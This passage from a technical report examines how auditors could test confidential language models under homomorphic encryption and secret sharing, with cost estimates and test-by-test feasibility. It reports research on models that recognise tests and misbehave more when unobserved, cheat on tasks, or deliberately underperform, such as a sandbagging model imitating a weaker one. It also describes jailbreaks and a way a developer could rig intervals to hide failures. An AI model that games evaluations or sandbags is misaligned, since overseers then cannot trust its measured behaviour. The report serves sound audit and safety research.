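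softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / (sum of all the softmax(x)ⱼ²).

For example, the softmax of the scores 1 and 0 is 0.731 and 0.269. Their squares are 0.534 and 0.072, and dividing each square by their total gives 0.881 and 0.119, the softmax of the doubled scores, 2 and 0. A second polynomial replaces the division. Most layers need two doublings, but the last layer needs five.

Approximations that work for one model can fail on another. Yu and colleagues found that the softmax methods of NEXUS and MOAI fail on Llama-3-8B because its scores cover a much wider range than these methods can handle.

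### How closely the approximated model matches

Both teams compared Llama-3-8B with an approximated version that they had not retrained. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. MRPC tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing.

| Measurement | Original model | Approximated model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Fan and colleagues | 12.67 | 12.79 |
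| Perplexity per word, Yu and colleagues | 8.83 | 8.83 |
| MRPC accuracy, Yu and colleagues | 71.32% | 71.57% |

The differences are small, but some of the evidence is limited. Fan and colleagues used eight passages totalling 1,016 predicted tokens, and they ran the polynomials without encryption. They report no perplexity for the encrypted model, though it produced the expected next token in all three runs on a separate prompt.

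The MRPC result also shows why an auditor shouldn't rely on average scores. The standard validation set has 408 sentence pairs, so the approximated model got one more right than the original. That could mean that one answer changed, or that 20 wrong answers became right and 19 right answers became wrong.

Less favourable inputs produce much larger errors. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025) reports a stress test of a small network on random inputs. The network's outputs were off by up to 121.69% under fully homomorphic encryption, compared with 23.46% with garbled circuits.

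In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) searched for inputs that push an activation out of its interval. For about 47% of the ordinary pictures they tried, a small change corrupted the output of a CIFAR-10 network. To prevent this, they calculate intervals that activations can't leave for any permitted input, and a guaranteed limit on the output error. Their method covers fully connected and convolutional layers, which isn't enough for a language model.

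This matters for safety tests because auditors often deliberately use strange inputs, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. Fan and colleagues found similar ranges in two collections of general English text, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee every input will stay within them. A jailbreak made of random-looking characters seems more likely to fall outside those ranges than ordinary text.

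### An agreement test

A model with replaced activations is a different model, so the auditor needs to know how often it and the original give different results on the same kind of prompt before applying a safety result to the original.

Li, Wu and Miao (2026), in *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference*, judge a replacement by whether the classifier still makes the same decision. An error is harmless if it is too small to close the gap between the two highest scores. Decisions on inputs with a narrow gap therefore change first. In a safety test, these inputs probably include prompts that the model only just refuses, often the ones that interest an auditor most. Li, Wu and Miao also stress that matching decisions on one set of inputs don't guarantee matching decisions on others.

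The auditor can't send its secret prompts to the original model through ordinary access without revealing them, but it can sacrifice some of them:

1. The developer fixes the polynomials and their intervals before it sees any test prompts.
2. The auditor picks some of its secret prompts at random for the comparison.
3. The auditor runs them on the original model through ordinary access and on the approximated model through the encrypted system, with random sampling switched off in both.
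4. The auditor grades both sets of answers in the same way and counts the prompts whose grades differ.

If none of 300 prompts gets a different grade, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of disagreement is below about 1%. If the approximated model then gives harmful answers to 2% of the remaining secret prompts, the original model's rate should be between 1% and 3%, ignoring sampling error in the 2% figure. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 percentage points would use up about 3,000 prompts, so the method is poorly suited to measuring very rare behaviour.

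Comparing grades is more useful than requiring identical text. If the two models chose the same token 99.9% of the time, and each choice were independent, about 61% of 500-token answers would match exactly. Most of the others might still deserve the same grade.

The auditor can also compare the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. *NanoZK* (2026), a system for proving that a language model ran correctly, makes this comparison using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The divergence stayed below 10⁻⁸ in a 12-layer test model, but *NanoZK* uses detailed lookup tables instead of polynomials. If the developer discloses the probabilities, the auditor could use this comparison to detect small differences before they change any grades.

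The auditor should count corrupted answers separately. When an activation leaves its interval, the model may produce nonsense, and a grader looking only for harmful content would mark that nonsense as safe. A developer could exploit this by choosing intervals that cover the activations from ordinary conversation but not those from the unusual prompts in a safety test.

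## The cost of running a whole language model

The earlier estimate of 2.2 core-hours per token covered only the auditor's linear arithmetic on Llama-3.1-8B with encrypted weights. Running the whole model also requires decryption, traffic between the two parties and several kinds of nonlinear operation.

### One token through one layer

A token enters each of the model's 32 layers as a list of 4,096 activations. The layer normalises the list and then performs attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Three matrices turn the activations into three new lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The model multiplies the query by the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for that token. Softmax turns the scores into fractions, which the model uses as weights to average the tokens' values. Llama does this in 32 parallel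 parts called heads and combines the results with another matrix.

After a second normalisation, two matrices each produce a list of 14,336 numbers. The model applies SiLU to one list, multiplies the two lists element by element, and uses a third matrix to reduce the result to 4,096 activations.

The table shows the work for one token when the text so far is 1,000 tokens long.

| Step | Type | Work in one layer |
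|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (twice) | Other nonlinear step | 4,096 squares and one inverse square root each time |
| Query, key and value matrices | Weights × activations | 25.2 million products, 6,144 outputs |
| Attention scores | Activations × activations | 4.1 million products |
| Softmax | Other nonlinear step | 32,000 exponentials |
| Weighted values | Activations × activations | 4.1 million products |
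| Attention output matrix | Weights × activations | 16.8 million products, 4,096 outputs |
| Two expanding matrices | Weights × activations | 117.4 million products, 28,672 outputs |
| SiLU | Other nonlinear step | 14,336 values |
| Gating product | Activations × activations | 14,336 products |
| Reducing matrix | Weights × activations | 58.7 million products, 4,096 outputs |

Fan and colleagues divide the operations in the same way for their fully homomorphic version of the model. Only the products of weights and activations suit Paillier directly, but they make up about 96% of the multiplications here. This share falls as the text gets longer, because attention scores each new token against every earlier one. At about 27,000 tokens, attention takes as many multiplications as the weight products.

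When both factors are activations, each party holds only a share of each. Suppose the activations are 10 and 7, which the auditor holds as 4 and 5 and the developer as 6 and 2. The product is

(4 + 6)(5 + 2) = 4 × 5 + 6 × 2 + 4 × 2 + 6 × 5 = 70.

The auditor can compute 4 × 5 alone, and the developer can compute 6 × 2. The other two products mix the parties' shares, so the developer encrypts its shares, and the auditor multiplies them by its own and blinds the results. Multiplying two activations therefore takes two encrypted multiplications instead of one, and the developer must encrypt new numbers for every token.

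### Traffic for one token

The matrices in one layer produce 43,008 outputs. With encrypted weights, the auditor has to send each output to the developer in blinded form. At 512 bytes per ciphertext, this comes to 22 MB per layer, or about 1 MB if each ciphertext holds 21 outputs. Over 32 layers, the total per token is about 705 MB with one output per ciphertext and 34 MB with 21.

Each generated token also needs a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. These scores add 66 MB unpacked or 3 MB packed. In the prompt, only the last position needs them.

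If the auditor encrypts its prompts instead, it also has to send each layer's 26,624 matrix inputs. Without packing, this adds about 436 MB per token, and packing helps only if several prompts run at once.

The nonlinear steps can require far more traffic than the linear ones. At MiniONN's rate of about 64 kB per ReLU, the SiLUs alone would require 29 GB per token. Newer protocols need much less. BumbleBee, which combines lattice-based encryption with additive shares, exchanged about 6.3 GB, or roughly 0.8 GB per token, to process eight tokens with LLaMA-7B, a similar model.

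Each generated token involves about 71,600 packed ciphertexts, which also add computation. Giving them all fresh masks takes the auditor about 0.24 core-hours, and decrypting them takes the developer about 0.06 core-hours if it works modulo p² and q² separately. This brings the total to about 2.5 core-hours per token, still excluding the nonlinear steps.

### Waiting for messages

Seven steps in each layer need both parties: the two normalisations, the attention scores, softmax, the weighted values, SiLU and the gating product. If each step takes one exchange, a token needs 7 × 32 = 224 exchanges across the 32 layers. At 50 milliseconds per exchange, that takes about 11 seconds.

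The parties could save a few exchanges by merging steps, for example by computing SiLU and the gating product in the same garbled circuit. But softmax alone often takes several exchanges, so the real delay would probably be longer. Moving the two parties' machines closer together would shorten the delay, though faster processors wouldn't. In a single data centre, where an exchange can take half a millisecond, the delay falls to about 0.1 seconds per token.

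The model can process all the tokens of a prompt in one pass because the auditor knows them in advance, but it has to generate an answer one token at a time, since each new token is part of the input for the next. At 50 milliseconds per exchange, a 500-token answer therefore involves about 93 minutes of waiting.

Batching reduces the waiting time when there are many prompts. If the auditor runs 1,000 prompts together, each message can carry data for all of them, and the waiting still totals about 93 minutes, compared with 65 days if the prompts run one after another. With encrypted weights, however, batching saves almost no arithmetic or traffic, because every prompt has its own activations.

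Guessing several tokens ahead can also reduce the waiting. In *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025), the client uses a public model to draft the next few tokens, and the private model checks them all in one secure pass. The check accepts or rejects each drafted token by comparing the probabilities the two models give it. Even if it rejects them all, the pass produces one new token.

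Suppose an auditor drafts five tokens with the public model, and the private model accepts three and adds one of its own. The parties get four tokens for the waiting time of one, but they process six positions, so the arithmetic per token rises by half. The method probably helps least when the private model behaves differently from the public one, which may be when the auditor is most interested in its answers.

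### What researchers have measured

Most research on private language models uses BERT-base, which has about 110 million weights and is normally used to classify text, not generate it. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey, finds that most evaluations of cryptographic inference stop at models of about this size.

BOLT, a 2024 system that combines lattice-based encryption with additive shares, processed 128 tokens with BERT-base in 91 seconds on a local network, according to *Cerium*. NEXUS ran the whole computation under fully homomorphic encryption. *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive* (2025) reports that NEXUS ran a BERT-based model in 37.3 seconds on GPUs with 164 MB of traffic, 372.5 times less than BOLT. This implies that BOLT used about 61 GB.

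Later hybrid systems are still interactive but need less traffic. *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025) reports 21 times less traffic than BOLT. *EncFormer* (2026) reduces it by a further factor of 1.4, but is still about 30,000 times slower than running the same models unencrypted. An input that BERT-base processes in 4.5 milliseconds unencrypted takes roughly two minutes with EncFormer.

*PUMA* (2023) was the first system tested on a model with seven billion weights. It uses three computing parties, and each holds two of the three shares of every weight and activation. No party can read the model alone, but any two could reconstruct it. In an audit, the third party could be a neutral organisation, though the developer would have to trust it not to collude with the auditor.

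*From Models to Services* reports that *PUMA* takes about five minutes per token. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) lists 200 seconds for *PUMA* and 832 seconds for the 2023 version of BumbleBee, which needs only two parties. Later tests of BumbleBee took about eight minutes. The 2025 paper's own method takes 1.61 seconds per token when it processes 1,000 tokens at once. However, it is designed for models fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights to an existing model. The method would be useful if a developer's secret were a modified version of a public model.

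Other systems are faster because they make different trust assumptions. *FuseFSS* (2026) uses two servers and prepares keys in advance for each run. The servers must not combine their information, and someone has to generate the keys.

The best results on Llama-3-8B are for prompts encrypted with fully homomorphic encryption. *Cerium* processes a 128-token prompt and produces the first token of the answer in 43 seconds on eight Nvidia B200 processors, or 241 seconds on one. Without encryption, one B200 takes 0.02 seconds, so encryption makes the computation about 12,000 times slower on the same hardware.

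Memory is also a problem, even though *Cerium* doesn't encrypt the weights. Its encryption scheme, CKKS, requires them in a polynomial form that would take 112 TB. *Cerium* reduces this to 982 GB by exploiting repeated patterns. The Paillier-encrypted model takes only 196 GB, with 21 weights per ciphertext.

Fan and colleagues process a 128-token prompt in 366 seconds on one H100, an older Nvidia processor. They also describe a system that ran Llama-2-7B on a 4,096-token input in 85 seconds, using eight consumer graphics cards. Only the last 128 tokens were encrypted, but that would suit an audit where long public instructions come before a short secret question.

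### Generating answers under encryption

Reading a prompt suits CKKS better than generating an answer does. A CKKS ciphertext in these systems can hold 32,768 numbers, and a prompt has enough activations to fill it. A single new token has only 4,096 activations at most points in the network, which would leave seven-eighths of the ciphertext empty.

*Cachemir*, by Yu and colleagues, fills the empty space with copies of the same activations, so that one operation can do several parts of a matrix multiplication. To avoid recomputing the encrypted keys and values of earlier tokens, it stores them, which takes about 17 GB for 1,024 tokens. *Cachemir* reports a time of 1.61 minutes per token on one A100, an Nvidia processor from 2020. Refreshing ciphertexts takes more than half of that time.

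That figure may be optimistic. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ROSETTA*, reimplemented *Cachemir* and got 8.2 to 9.8 minutes per token on the same type of processor, depending on the length of the text. The two teams share members, and both estimated the total by timing the parts of the model separately.

*ROSETTA* takes 5.2 to 6.8 minutes. It does most of the computation in CKKS but switches to TFHE, another fully homomorphic scheme, for some nonlinear functions. TFHE can look up a function's value in a table, which is faster than evaluating a high-degree polynomial when there are few values to process. For example, softmax requires an exponential for every score but only one division per head, so *ROSETTA* does the exponentials in CKKS and the division in TFHE. Perplexity on Llama-3-8B rose by an average of 1.6%.

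In *Cachemir* and *ROSETTA*, the client must decrypt the scores for each position, choose a token and send it back. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, let the server choose each token under encryption, so the client can go offline until the answer is ready. Their system, AR-HE, takes 544 seconds per token to run GPT-2 small, a model about the size of BERT-base, on an H100. For Llama-3-8B, they project that refreshing ciphertexts alone would take 0.44 hours per token, even with cached attention keys and values.

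An auditor could easily stay online to choose the tokens on the client's side, but this saved only about 2.2% of server time in Kanpak and Unat's tests. The developer might still prefer AR-HE because the auditor receives only the chosen tokens, not the score of every possible token.

| System | Model | Hardware | Time | Traffic | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | BERT-base | Local network | 91 s per input | About 61 GB | Lattice encryption and shares |
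| NEXUS | BERT-based | Graphics processors | 37.3 s per input | 164 MB | CKKS |
| THOR | BERT-base | One A100 | 602 s per input | – | CKKS |
| *Cerium* | BERT-base | Eight B200s | 8.8 s per input | – | CKKS |
| *PUMA* | LLaMA-7B | Three parties | 200–300 s per token | – | Three-party shares |
| BumbleBee | LLaMA-7B | Two 64-core machines | About 8 min for one new token | 6.3 GB | Lattice encryption and shares |
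| *Cerium* | Llama-3-8B | Eight B200s | 43 s to the first token | – | CKKS |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 366 s per 128-token prompt | – | CKKS |
| *Cachemir* | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | 1.6 min per token; 8.2–9.8 when reimplemented | – | CKKS |
| *ROSETTA* | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | 5.2–6.8 min per token | – | CKKS and TFHE |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | One H100 | 544 s per token | – | CKKS |

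### Why none of these systems uses Paillier

None of the systems in the table uses Paillier. Its inability to multiply two encrypted numbers, which fully homomorphic schemes can do, is only part of the reason, because hybrid systems no longer use Paillier even for linear layers, which don't require that operation.

*Nimbus* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest comparison. It follows the same steps as the Paillier version with encrypted weights and additive shares, but with a lattice scheme, which it uses only for addition and for multiplication by known numbers.

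The lattice scheme is much faster because it works with small numbers. A Paillier ciphertext is one 4,096-bit number, and multiplying two of them takes a processor thousands of elementary multiplications. A lattice ciphertext is a long list of numbers that each fit in one or two machine words. A processor can multiply each number by an activation separately, and graphics processors are very good at this.

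By a rough count, Paillier takes about 1,800 elementary multiplications per weight, with 21 weights per ciphertext and 32-bit shares. A lattice scheme with two-word numbers takes one or two dozen, around a hundredth as many, though the exact ratio varies with the settings.

*Nimbus* ran linear layers 2.9 to 12.5 times faster than BumbleBee, and the whole of BERT-base 2.7 to 4.7 times faster. Its end-to-end tests used only BERT-base, so its performance on an eight-billion-weight model is uncertain. The client does most of the encrypted arithmetic and so needs a powerful computer, but an auditor using Paillier would need far more computing power.

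### The cost of an audit

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 short prompts to Llama-3.1-8B and gets a 500-token reply to each. That is 500,000 tokens, not counting the prompts. An agent evaluation, in which the model works through long tasks using software tools, could be much larger. The table assumes 100 tasks of 50,000 tokens each, with the model generating every token.

| Cost | 1,000 answers of 500 tokens | 100 agent tasks of 50,000 tokens |
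|---|---|---|
| Paillier arithmetic for linear layers | 1.25 million core-hours | 12.5 million core-hours |
| Packed traffic for linear outputs | 18 TB | 184 TB |
| Total traffic at BumbleBee's rate | About 400 TB | About 4,000 TB |
| Waiting at 50 ms per exchange, with everything run in parallel | 1.6 hours | 6.5 days |
| Fully homomorphic alternative at *ROSETTA*'s fastest rate | 43,000 A100-hours | 430,000 A100-hours |

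If a core-hour costs 4 cents, the Paillier arithmetic for the smaller test would cost about $50,000 and take just over five days on 10,000 cores. Moving 400 TB over a ten-gigabit connection would take nearly four days. A well-funded auditor could afford this, though an ordinary graphics processor could run the same test without encryption in minutes.

The fully homomorphic version would cost about $86,000 at $2 per A100-hour, which is similar to the Paillier figure. It also includes the nonlinear steps and requires much less traffic. However, *ROSETTA* encrypts the prompts, whereas the Paillier estimate is for encrypted weights.

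The agent figures are too low because the context gets long. At an average of 25,000 earlier tokens, attention adds nearly as many multiplications per token as the weights require, and each attention multiplication takes more encrypted work. This would at least double the Paillier arithmetic. The waiting time might be shorter, since some of an agent task's text comes from tools and the model can process it in larger blocks.

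Tests with very short answers need much less computation under fully homomorphic encryption. If the auditor asks 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 128 tokens each and needs a one-token answer to each, the test would take about 67 B200-hours at *Cerium*'s speed. On eight processors, it would take around 12 hours. With Paillier and encrypted weights, the same test would need about 300,000 core-hours, because the auditor has to do the linear arithmetic for every token in the prompt.

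Llama-3.1-8B is also small compared with leading commercial models. The largest model in the same family, Llama-3.1-405B, has about 50 times as many weights, so its linear arithmetic would take about 50 times as much computation. The delay and output size would grow by less. Its 126 layers would raise the minimum delay from 11 seconds per token to 44, and its packed linear outputs would take up about 480 MB instead of 34 MB. For a model of that size, the half-million-token test would need more than 60 million core-hours, or about $2.5 million at the same price.

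## Which safety tests remain possible

Every test of a confidential model starts by running the model on some text. For Llama-3.1-8B with encrypted weights, this takes about 2.5 core-hours per token, not counting the nonlinear steps. Tests differ in how many tokens they need, what else they compute and which numbers someone has to decrypt. This section assumes that the developer encrypts the weights and that the two parties hold every activation as additive shares. A test is feasible if a well-funded auditor could run it at a useful size, and feasible at small scale if such an auditor could run only a limited number of cases.

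### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest test to run. The auditor gives the model a question with answers labelled A to D and compares the model's scores for those four letters as the next token. The model's last matrix has one row for each of 128,256 tokens, and the parties need only the four rows for those letters. The developer learns that the test is multiple-choice, which reveals little. The developer sends the auditor its shares of the four scores, and only the auditor sees the result.

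The letter with the highest score is the model's answer, so nobody has to compute softmax under encryption. After decryption, the auditor can work out how likely each letter is relative to the others. If A scores 1.1 more than B, the model is about three times as likely to choose A as B, because e^1.1 is about 3. Bucknall and colleagues point out that these probabilities save the auditor from asking the same question repeatedly. If a model picks the right letter 30% of the time, the auditor would need about 2,100 sampled answers to measure that rate with a standard error of one percentage point, but can calculate it from the scores of a single run.

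Releasing scores carries some risk. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that an evaluator could use a model's output probabilities to work out the size of its layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the full list of 128,256 scores is a linear function of 4,096 activations, so someone with more than 4,096 such lists could discover that number. Releasing only four scores per question doesn't give an evaluator enough information to do this.

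At 4 cents per core-hour, the 1,000-question test from the previous section would cost about $12,000, so this test is feasible.

### Written answers

Tests for dangerous capabilities and tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests usually need written answers. Choosing each token of an answer requires finding the largest of 128,256 scores. That takes 128,255 comparisons, which Paillier can't do on encrypted numbers. Garbled circuits can do them, but at MiniONN's rate they would add about 8 GB of traffic per token.

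It takes less work for the developer to send its shares of all the scores to the auditor and let the auditor choose the token. But these long lists of scores reveal the size of the layers, so the developer may prefer the comparisons.

The auditor grades the finished answers on its own computers, so grading needs no encryption. Refusal tests need relatively little computation because the first 20 tokens of an answer usually show whether the model has refused. With 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, a refusal test takes about as much computation as the multiple-choice test. A capability test with 500-token answers takes five times as much, so it is feasible only at small scale.

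Bucknall and colleagues say that evaluators need a version of the model without safeguards to measure the most it can do, because the normal version may refuse. The developer would have to encrypt that version too, which takes another 196 GB. The developer's safety filters are usually separate models that read prompts and answers. They can't read encrypted ones, so the results describe the model without the filters that protect the public product.

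### Red-teaming and agent tasks

In adaptive red-teaming, the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour and bases each prompt on the model's last answer. The auditor can still do the encrypted arithmetic in advance, so the main difficulty is the waiting time. At 50 milliseconds per exchange, a conversation with 20 answers of 500 tokens each takes about 31 hours, though many conversations can run in parallel. Red-teaming is therefore feasible only at small scale.

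Some red-teaming techniques suit encryption better because they use large batches of prompts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted hidden behaviours in 56 language models and had an AI investigator look for them with various tools. The most successful tools used a second model to write many different prompts at once. Some prompts gave the model plain text to continue instead of a chat, and others supplied the first words of its answer. These techniques change only the input, so they need no extra encrypted operations.

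In an agent task, the auditor decrypts each command the model sends to a tool, runs it on its own machines and returns the result to the model as text, so the tools don't need encryption. But a single 50,000-token task takes at least 125,000 core-hours, so agent tests are impractical apart from a few short tasks. Secure enclaves (hardware-protected computing environments) look more suitable, since Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle there than computing power.

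### Why auditors want to look inside the model

If the prompts aren't secret, an auditor can run all of these tests through the developer's ordinary interface with a tiny fraction of the computation. Encryption is more valuable if it lets the auditor do something the interface doesn't allow, such as examine activations.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output probabilities and selected activations, and white-box access adds full activations and gradients. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit to giving evaluators access to internal components where appropriate (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, 2026). In practice, grey-box and white-box access are still highly limited,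 according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

One reason to inspect a model's internals is that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which removing remarks about being tested from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic found written signs of test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 0.8%, and unwritten signs at a rate of 6.5%.

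Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar cases in Claude Opus 4.6 (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Some descriptions indicated that Claude was treating a situation as a test without saying so.

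It is less clear how much a model's awareness of being tested affects the results. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's reviewers linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report published with the model, Anthropic said the behavioural effects had so far been modest.

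Ordinary queries can detect some of these effects too. In a tentative experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one task, but in 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. This shows that telling the model about a test changes its behavior, but not how often the model infers that a task may be a test when the prompt doesn't say so.

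Queries can also miss behaviour that has a rare trigger. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses a model that misbehaves only under a condition that is rare in tests but common in real use. If one test prompt in 10,000 meets the condition, an auditor needs about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. With far fewer prompts, no analysis of the outputs can reliably estimate the risk.

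Srivastava shows that access to the model's internals can solve this problem, but only if the auditor has a good detector for the condition and examples from real use. According to the formula, an auditor whose detector is right 90% of the time would need about 62,000 examples to estimate the risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If each example is 100 tokens long, processing them all under Paillier would take about 15 million core-hours.

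### When ordinary queries are enough

*AuditBench* is good evidence that auditors often don't need internal access. With ordinary chat, Sheshadri and colleagues' AI investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best prompting tools raised this to 52–58%, and every tool that used activations did worse than those prompting tools. One activation tool, meant to make the model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

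These results depend heavily on how the model learned its behaviour. The prompting tools helped most with models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. They helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared when those models had also received the tougher of two kinds of training against confessing.

In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor using only queries succeeded more often with models whose planted bias appeared in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. Queries therefore seem to work well for behaviour that shows up in text. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* lists problems that queries can't reliably detect, including suppressed capabilities and dangerous knowledge that the developer tried but failed to remove.

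An auditor should therefore start with queries and use internal tests for what queries are likely to miss. Even internal tests are limited if the auditor can test only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that serious risks can arise while a company uses a model internally, and that many depend on the company's procedures. Encryption could let an auditor test earlier versions of the model, but examining the procedures requires access to the company itself. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun to give the evaluator METR this access.

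### Linear probes

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations, to look for models that deliberately underperform. They trained the probes on activations recorded after they told a model to play an honest or a dishonest character.

One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team tried to identify which ones. One of the underperforming models, Cedar, had learned to imitate a weaker model. The second team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers, but the probes gave it high deception scores on many tests.

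The toy key from earlier shows how an auditor could compute such a score. Suppose the probe's coefficients are 2 and −1 and the activations are 8 and 5, so the score should be 2 × 8 − 1 × 5 = 11. The auditor's shares of the activations are 5 and 1, and the developer's are 3 and 4.

1. The developer encrypts its shares as 683 and 1062 and sends them to the auditor.
2. The auditor squares 683 and multiplies the result by the modular inverse of 1062, which is 248. This gives 683² × 248 mod 1225 = 272, an encryption of 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2.
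3. The auditor adds a secret 10 to the encrypted value, using a fresh mask. The new ciphertext is 1046.
4. The developer decrypts 1046 to 12 and sends that number back. The auditor subtracts 10 to get 2.
5. The auditor computes its own part of the score, 2 × 5 − 1 × 1 = 9, and adds the 2 to get 11.

The auditor learns the score but not the activations, and the developer learns neither the score nor the coefficients. To turn the score into a probability, the auditor can apply the nonlinear function after decryption.

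For Llama-3.1-8B, the developer would need to encrypt 4,096 shares for each token, which takes about 50 seconds on one core. That is less than 1% of the compute needed to run the model on the token. The score is a weighted sum of activations, which the parties can compute only after completing every earlier nonlinear step. To probe the sixteenth of the 32 layers, they must run the first 16 and exchange messages at least 112 times. They can skip the later layers if the auditor is testing text it already has.

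The auditor also needs suitable coefficients. A simple method is to average the activations from honest examples and from dishonest ones, then subtract one average from the other. Each party can do this with its own shares. The auditor can see the coefficients only if the developer agrees to reveal those averages. If both parties keep the coefficients secret, computing a score requires multiplying two secret numbers, which takes an extra exchange.

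A probe can also give false alarms. Taylor and colleagues found that double negatives raised the deception scores of one harmless model. Another harmless model looked suspicious when compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not with a larger set. An auditor therefore needs many ordinary conversations for comparison. Probing is still feasible because these conversations can be short and the model doesn't have to generate answers.

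Each score gives the auditor one equation in the activations, so 4,096 different probes at the same position would reveal them all. The developer needs to limit how many scores it releases.

### Steering

When activations are split into additive shares, the auditor can add a steering vector without encryption. If an activation is 10, with the auditor holding 4 and the developer holding 6, the auditor can add 3 by changing its share to 7. The developer can't detect this change from its share, so it should agree with the auditor in advance on which changes to allow.

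The parties can use a vector that neither of them knows. Sheshadri and colleagues made their vectors by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt. Each party can do the same subtraction on its own shares, then add the result to its shares of the test activations.

Steering can help counter test awareness. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some forms of misbehaviour increased. An auditor can suppress a known direction with two linear operations, using a probe to measure how strongly the direction is present and then subtracting that amount of the vector.

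The computation in a steering test goes into generating answers with and without steering. For 200 prompts of 100 tokens and answers of 500 tokens, generating both sets would take about 600,000 core-hours, so steering is feasible at small scale. Only the auditor needs to see the answers.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to split activations into recognisable features, such as mentions of a particular topic. Its encoder computes a weighted sum for each feature, then usually applies ReLU or a similar function. Its decoder reconstructs the activations by multiplying each feature by a vector and adding up the results.

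The decoder is linear, so an auditor who knows its weights can compute it under Paillier encryption. The encoder is partly linear because each feature is a linear probe followed by a nonlinear function, which the auditor can apply after decrypting the probe's score. Checking ten chosen features is therefore as easy as using ten probes. To strengthen one feature, the auditor can add its decoder vector to the activations, as in ordinary steering.

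Searching through every feature takes more work and is feasible only at small scale. With 65,536 features, the linear part would add roughly 0.7 core-hours per token in each layer the auditor examines. If the parties hide the individual scores, they also have to apply ReLU under a secure protocol, which requires about 4 GB of traffic per token at MiniONN's rate.

Training an autoencoder usually takes activations from hundreds of millions of tokens, which is impractical under Paillier, so the developer would have to supply a trained one and the auditor would have to trust it. The auditor may not lose much without one. Autoencoders gave Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator little benefit. Taylor and colleagues found some suspicious features with them but were unsure they would have identified the underperforming models.

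The written descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used need more computation than an autoencoder. A copy of the whole model writes them, so a 100-token description takes about as much computation as generating 100 more tokens.

### Searching for failures with gradients

A gradient shows how a small change in each input would affect an output. Auditors can use gradients to search for a string of text that bypasses a model's safeguards.

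Computing a gradient requires a backward pass, which carries an error signal from the output back through every layer. In a linear layer, the parties multiply this signal by the same weights as in the forward pass, but add the products along columns instead of rows. Each packed ciphertext holds 21 weights that share a multiplier in the forward pass but need different ones in the backward pass. The developer would therefore have to supply a second encrypted copy of the weights, packed differently, which would take another 196 GB.

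At each nonlinear step, the parties also have to multiply the signal by the function's slope. For ReLU, the slope is 1 if the activation is positive and 0 if it is negative. Because the activation is secret, this multiplication requires another interactive protocol.

Computing a single gradient is feasible, but a search needs many. In a search with 500 steps and 500 candidate prompts of 100 tokens at each step, testing the candidates alone would take more than 60 million core-hours, which is impractical. Revealing the gradients could also expose the weights. In the small linear layer with weights 2 and 5, the gradient with respect to the inputs is also 2 and 5.

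The auditor can instead search for test prompts on an open model and then try them on the confidential one, though some may not work there.

### Fine-tuning to reveal hidden abilities

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model normally hides. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct answer to a task restored full performance on that task in every underperforming model. Their investigators correctly classified one of the five models before they could use training, and two afterward.

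The basic training rule is

new weight = old weight − step size × error signal × activation.

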